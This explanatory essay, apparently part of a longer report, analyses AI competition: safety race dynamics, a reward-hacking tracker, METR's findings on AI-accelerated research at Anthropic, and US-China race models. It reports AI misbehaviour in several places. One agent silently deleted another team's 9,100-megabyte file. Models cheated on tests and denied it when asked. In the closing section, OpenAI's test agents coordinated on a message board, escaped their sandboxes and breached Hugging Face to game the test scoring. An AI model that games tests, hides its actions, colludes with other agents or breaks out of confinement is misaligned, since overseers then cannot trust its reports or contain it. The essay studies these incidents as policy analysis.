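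Amodei's main example of how responsible practices spread between AI companies is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei compares the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it.

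He also admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Amodei is well placed to know what recruits tell him, but he is also defending his own company. His account is most convincing for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply, such as publishing a safety policy or filtering dangerous requests. It is less convincing for a slower pace, because a company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard applies only when the cost is similar or lower, and even then does not require a delay.

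The theory also assumes that there are good practices to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Rivals can become safer by imitating the best company if safety is mostly careful work, but they could all imitate it and still fail if nobody yet knows how to align much stronger systems.

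### What the cheating tests can show

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which includes a test of *reward hacking*. This is when an AI agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or crossing a boundary it was supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

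Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, with repeated runs, and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Models | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
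| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences may be noise, but the large ones are real, which is clear even without a confidence interval. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is wide but far from the rate for Grok 4.7.

This spread counts against a simple version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which competition forces every company to sell agents that cheat often. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rates even though it was releasing models quickly under intense competition. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so pressure on the company as a whole cannot explain the differences between them. Each model's age, size and training probably matter a great deal.

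But we can't tell from the tracker how much competition raises or lowers cheating, because all the models come from competing companies and there are no similar models built without that competition to compare them with. Comparing rushed and unrushed releases from the same developer, or cheating rates before and after a rival's major launch, would be more informative.

The low cheating rates at the top are consistent with the race to the top, but ordinary product competition could also explain them. Customers don't want an agent that fakes its work or deletes their files, so developers have a commercial reason to fix these problems. They have less reason to fix dangers that buyers don't notice or that mostly affect other people. Good results on cheating are therefore weak evidence that the market also rewards protection against dangers such as the theft of a model or its misuse to make weapons.

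A company's place in one ranking is a poor guide to its overall safety, because other tests give different results. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

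The tracker may matter more for its effect on future competition. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests. An independent ranking lets buyers compare models and gives companies a reason to improve their scores. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

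### Would falling share prices slow the contest?

In autumn 2026 investors began to doubt the spending on AI. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

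Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, and nervous lenders charge higher interest. If this lasts, companies will start fewer data centers, and some weaker developers may drop out or merge. In Gan's model, the danger is lower when fewer companies are racing.

In the short run, though, the fall could intensify the race. Companies still owe money on the leases and equipment they have signed for, and much of the computing capacity for the next year or so is probably already built or under construction. A developer that can no longer count on cheap capital needs revenue sooner, which gives it a reason to release sooner. Investors may also become choosier and back only the apparent leaders, which would make it harder for companies that fall behind to raise money. A company close to failure has a further reason to make a risky release, since its owners have little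 left to lose if it goes wrong.

Companies with tighter budgets might also cut safety work. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, this is how having fewer resources can raise risk. A long slump would most likely bring more pressure to release over the next year, then slower growth in computing. A brief one might change little, because the largest builders can also draw on profitable older businesses.

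## How automating AI research shortens the time to react

A slump in investment would slow the growth of computing power, but AI also improves when researchers find better ways to use the computing power they have. Developers now give much of this research to their own models. If taken far enough, this trend would lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress in that direction and adds, "We are not there yet".

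### How the loop works

Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, such as a different way of rewarding it. Someone writes the code, and a cluster of chips runs a small experiment. The researchers interpret the result, decide what to try next, and eventually train a large model with the changes that worked. AI models already write most of the code at the leading developers and help choose experiments. A better model speeds up this work, so the next improved model arrives sooner.

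The loop can break at several points. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks how much research labor a better model adds, how much that labor achieves with the same computing power for experiments, and how much the extra research improves the next model. Progress keeps accelerating if a 10% better model leads to a further gain of more than 10% in the same time, but the effect fades if the further gain is smaller.

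A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* separates the two and finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. To find these savings, they need labor, compute for experiments, and the judgment to choose worthwhile experiments.

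### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

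The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR warned that the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

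METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. This is plausible, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results.

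Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Competition is therefore one reason outsiders lack the evidence they need to judge how fast the race is going.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section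 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On November 10, in an amended prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Counting expectations gives an earlier warning, but the wording also let Anthropic avoid conceding that its existing models might have met the threshold months before. Whether existing models met the threshold matters because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply to models that could double the pace of AI progress.

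### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

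Large speed-ups are hard to achieve. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher would work only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to save nearly all the time spent on at least nine-tenths of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people directing it, though researchers described "signs of life".

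Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the speedup instead comes from extra compute for experiments, which a company has a strong incentive to buy when its researchers become faster. In Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold increase in labor alone makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, but so does a 3.5-fold increase in both labor and experiment compute. Counting the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

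### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI has also published evidence of acceleration. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

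*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of the record, done for METR. The record gives the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The analysis fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

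Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The old rate may be a poor baseline, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training. Part of the sevenfold acceleration may therefore be a return to pretraining after a long pause. The sample of code is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Even if the curve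 is accurate, loss alone cannot show whether the drop in loss came from AI, human ideas or larger training runs.

### Can models choose the experiments?

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment separately from coding. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The benchmark compares how much computing each researcher needs to reach a given score. Its human baseline is the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

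Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The newest models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the best models' final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, no faster than before.

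TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, and choosing problems seems harder for AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In a test by Anthropic, models predicted which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. People may therefore keep setting research directions for some time after models take over most of the experiments.

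### What double speed does to a lead and a safety review

Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of its follower, and progress then doubles in speed, either for both companies or only for the leader.

| | Old speed | Both twice as fast | Only the leader twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the follower needs to match the leader's present model | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Lead left if the leader pauses for three months | 3 months | None | 3 months |
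| Lead after a year in which nobody pauses | 6 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Progress the leader makes during a three-month safety review, in months at the old speed | 3 | 6 | 6 |

If automation doubles the pace of AI research for both the leader and its rivals, a three-month pause is enough to erase what used to be a six-month lead. A three-month safety review is also further out of date when it ends, because AI has advanced twice as far in the meantime. If only the leader speeds up, it can pause with less risk of being overtaken. Its lead may also grow very large, which raises the question of whether it could dominate its rivals.

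AI can also speed up some safety work, but outside evaluators still have to negotiate access and legislatures still have to debate. METR's study took 11 weeks. If its central estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 22 weeks.

A company without rivals could automate its research too. Competition adds pressure to hand over work before anyone has properly checked it.

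### Why outsiders see progress late

An *internal model* is one that a developer uses but has not released. Developers can use a model for research immediately, but they need time to test it and prepare it for customers. They may also delay its release to keep rivals from studying it. If a developer releases each model three months after starting to use it, the public sees capabilities that are three months old. If automating research doubles the speed of progress, the same delay hides as much progress as six months did before.

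*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in METR's numbers, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, a skeptic could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Some experts had underestimated the change, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

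Developers can also run their models with far more compute than ordinary customers can afford, so tests of the public version may understate what the same model can do inside the company. A rival government that judges the size of a lead from released products could be wrong by months. Hidden progress also makes a promise to slow down harder to trust, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Will compute and experiments limit the loop?

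The main objection is that thinking faster does not make experiments run faster. A company with ten times the research labor but the same number of chips will soon have more ideas than it can test. Some discoveries may also appear only in very large models, which take a long time to train. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute slows AI progress as a whole. But their model assumes that software alone can't produce runaway progress, so it can't be used to judge whether such progress is possible.

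*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), contains evidence on both sides of the question of whether limited compute would slow AI progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This weakens the case that progress requires ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments need a lot of it, a shortage of chips could still slow the search for better algorithms.

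Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest form of the objection, because progress doubled without faster growth in compute. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, that inference is much weaker. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible and says an ever-accelerating loop "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without such a loop.

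Tests in the physical world are a different kind of limit. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the best AI agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria when choosing the next step in real biology projects. The grading assumes that the laboratory's own choice was right, so the score may understate the agents' ability. In any case, slow laboratory work will delay new drugs more than new AI models, because most AI research is done on computers.

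Some measurements would help to separate the two views:

| What to measure | If the loop keeps accelerating | If compute limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress as AI adds research labor | Keeps rising | Levels off while labor still grows |
| Algorithmic gains with experiment compute held constant | Stay fast or speed up | Slow down |
| Whether gains found in small experiments carry over to large models | Usually | Often not |
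| Final scores on tests such as TasteVal | Start rising faster | Keep to the old trend |

Outsiders can track the last of these, but public tests are getting worse at telling strong models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, and a test that models have nearly mastered can make progress seem to slow when it has not. The other three measurements need data from inside the companies. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them.

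## Why the United States and China each feel compelled to continue

METR could see the figures that Anthropic kept from the public, but neither the American nor the Chinese government can send evaluators into the other country's AI companies. Each has to guess how good the other's internal models are, and underestimating them could be dangerous.

### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke the same steps in return. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict, as long as each doubts the other's intentions and fears what will happen if it waits.

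A government that announced a pause in AI development and kept its word would have no easy way to prove it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data center, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model.

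A rival's lead may also be dangerous in itself. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops nearly every incoming missile. A country with such a system might be able to attack a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence used them. But a defense ministry will be reluctant to rely on his view when the country's survival is at stake.

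Export controls are an example of how a defensive step looks from the other side. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly on the grounds that they could strengthen China's military. A few weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. To Beijing, that sounds like containment. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and splitting the AI supply chain in two. As a result, the essay argues, trust between major powers is falling and there has been little progress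 on controlling military AI or assessing risks jointly.

China has responded by developing its own chips and, since 2023, by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. American officials can treat both steps as reasons for tighter export controls. But Washington has also loosened its controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing either.

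Chip controls could help even if the goal is a slower pace, because they could give the leader more time to pause before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer discoveries to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The 12 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the 81% is derived from it, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size. The controls also affect the rival immediately, while the pause they are supposed to make possible may never happen.

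### A race that neither side can leave alone

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. The *rivalry coefficient* ψ measures how much a country minds its rival's progress. If alignment work slows capability gains, each country does as little of it as it can.

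The formula has no term for the danger that both countries share, although Catalini and colleagues discuss it in words. The table below adds such a term, using invented numbers. A country reaches a capability of 4 by racing and 2 by pausing, ψ is 0.5, and each country that races creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | US 1, China 1 | US −1, China 2 |
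| **US races** | US 2, China −1 | US 0, China 0 |

As in the game between two developers, both race and end up with 0 when they could have had 1.

The temptation to race is the same at any value of ψ, because racing always gives a country 2 more in capability and takes away 1 for the added danger, whether or not it minds what its rival does. But ψ changes how much the two countries lose when both race. Compared with both pausing, they are equally well off if ψ is 0, and each is 2 worse off if ψ is 1.

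Hostility makes the trap worse, but the trap exists because each country gains more from its own racing than it loses from the danger this adds. If a country lost more than 2 from that added danger, it would pause whatever its rival did. Catalini and colleagues assume that governments put capability first because defeat by a rival seems immediate, while misalignment seems to lie in the future. That is plausible, but most of the argument depends on this assumption about how officials think.

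### A race that trust could prevent

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suppose, as people who want to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On these premises, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

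A state has to get past all of these dangers to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and they illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

This is a *trust dilemma*, the kind of game the two developers faced once racing alone became less attractive. Each country holds back if it trusts the other to do the same, but both can still race if each expects the other to.

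If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better once p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still work. The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman set the value of mutual restraint at 10. If that value were 3, the United States would need to be at least 50% confident that China would hold back.

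### Which beliefs change the game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both games in one model. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Loss of control harms each state by an amount C.

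For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and little randomness in who wins (σ = 0.1 in the paper), the formulas give one state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

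A government's incentives change when it thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and again at about 8.9 times. If it thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good, it will race whatever its rival does. If it thinks losing control would be four times as bad, it will pause as long as it is at least 31% confident that its rival will too. At twice as bad, it needs to be 79% confident, so a government that is only moderately worried needs much better evidence of its rival's restraint.

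The incentive to race also depends on what officials expect victory to bring. If W is 0.5 instead of 1, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.3 and 3.9, so an official who expects the loser to catch up within a few years, perhaps through espionage, has less reason to race than one who expects the winner to rule the world.

When one country has a clear lead, the two can prefer different choices. If C is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader prefers to pause even if the follower races, although this cuts its chance of winning to 62%. The follower prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its own chance from 12% to 38%. American opponents of a pause fear that a rival would take advantage of American caution in this way.

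When C is 4, two racing states both expect a net loss, but neither gains by stopping alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where states race despite an expected loss because they think coming second would be even worse.

Oddly, a state that "pauses" in the model still develops superintelligence, only with perfect safety, so one of two pausing states eventually wins. Neither would win while a real moratorium lasted, and governments would have to decide what that was worth to them. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. These are signs of wider concern, but they are weak evidence of how the few people who would make the decision weigh a catastrophe against a defeat.

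### The case for continuing

American advocates of racing argue first that China would not stop. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence and warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Even people who want a slowdown accept part of this argument. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, says in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that if one side refuses to be bound, other countries have little reason to slow down alone.

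China is also close enough to the United States in AI to benefit from an American pause. In a Chinese essay from September 2026, Zhou Li argues that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing, and notes that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in testing by Artificial Analysis that summer.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might accept a risk of extinction. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they consider domination as bad as extinction, they will build it.

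The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a lead can make AI safer, because a country well ahead can use part of its lead for alignment work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Falling behind would also hurt a US president politically. A president who paused and then watched China pull ahead would have to explain that choice to voters, and few voters would thank a president for preventing a disaster that never happened. Roussel and colleagues note that the four-year election cycle favors short-term decisions, even when they conflict with the country's long-term interest.

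These arguments are strong against stopping alone, with no checks and no response from the rival, but weaker as reasons to go as fast as possible. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the same officials would hold back if American restraint or an agreement lowered the 20% figure to below 10%. The example also assumes that an American superintelligence would remove the Chinese danger completely.

Aschenbrenner's plan has more steps that could fail. As Rendall and colleagues point out, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then have to accept American terms or be disarmed with bearable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead to make AI safer. Safety measures short of a pause may use up little of that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*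 argues that their effect on the race is so small that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt.

### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

China's reasons for continuing depend partly on whether "China" means its companies or its government. Alibaba's Wu and DeepSeek's Liang are planning for AI that improves AI, and so are others at Chinese companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, it would explain why they can pursue self-improvement without sounding very worried about where it leads.

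The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target date for AGI. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers often give away strong models, which fits this view because a country seeking a monopoly would normally keep its best work to itself. But giving models away could equally be a follower's tactic for winning users and undercutting American prices.

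Chinese official language on the dangers of AI has become much stronger. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary that treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed the American preference for letting markets lead. By September, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released that month, also covers loss of control.

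The November *Qiushi* essay went further, saying that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

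But the essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The July commentary said that halting AI development was not the answer to the risk. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects like climate warnings and disaster relief. It also called for keeping AI under human control, leaving room for industry to experiment, and opposing countries that put their own security above everyone else's. The last point is aimed at export controls. Chinese officials can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still regard American restrictions as the more urgent problem.

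On this evidence, leading Chinese companies are trying to build AI that improves itself, while the government's public priority is to spread AI through the economy. The companies' ambitions do not show that Beijing has a crash program for superintelligence. But it would be unwise to assume Beijing's present priorities will last, because the companies are building much of what such a program would need.

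Americans have reasons of their own to describe the contest as a race. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives spent years promoting this idea. Many of them probably believe it, but it also helps them argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States acts on the belief that China is racing, China may feel forced to start even if it isn't racing now.

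### The missile gap

Something similar happened early in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

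By September 1961, with the help of spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead. In 1958, analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union *could* build, and much of the public debate treated this as what it *would* build. People make the same mistake today if they treat China's chips and engineers as proof that its government is racing to superintelligence.

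The discovery didn't end the buildup, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of that period, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also thought the Soviet Union was expanding its forces partly in response. The belief in a race that wasn't happening had helped to cause a real one, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

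The comparison with the missile gap has limits. China's best models are real, and anyone can test the ones its companies release, so Americans may mainly be misjudging China's aims and its internal models. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, when American analysts thought it would probably not have one until 1953. American estimates of Soviet missiles fell once satellites could photograph launch sites, but a photograph of a data center can't show how good the models inside it are.

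## What followed the warning signs of 2026

American developers have not always known what was happening in their own data centers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own tests. In the following months, a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted it was safe to release their strongest models.

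Before a warning can change anything, someone must detect it and work out what it means, someone with authority must decide what to do, and people must act on that decision. These four warnings stalled at different steps.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in *sandboxes*, virtual computers that are supposed to be sealed off, without some of its usual safeguards, to see the most the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck left each other messages on a server that supplied them with software, and also used it to reach the internet.

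Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym's scoring worked, so they could cheat. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

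OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble well before that. The table is based on OpenAI's own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report. The September entry comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
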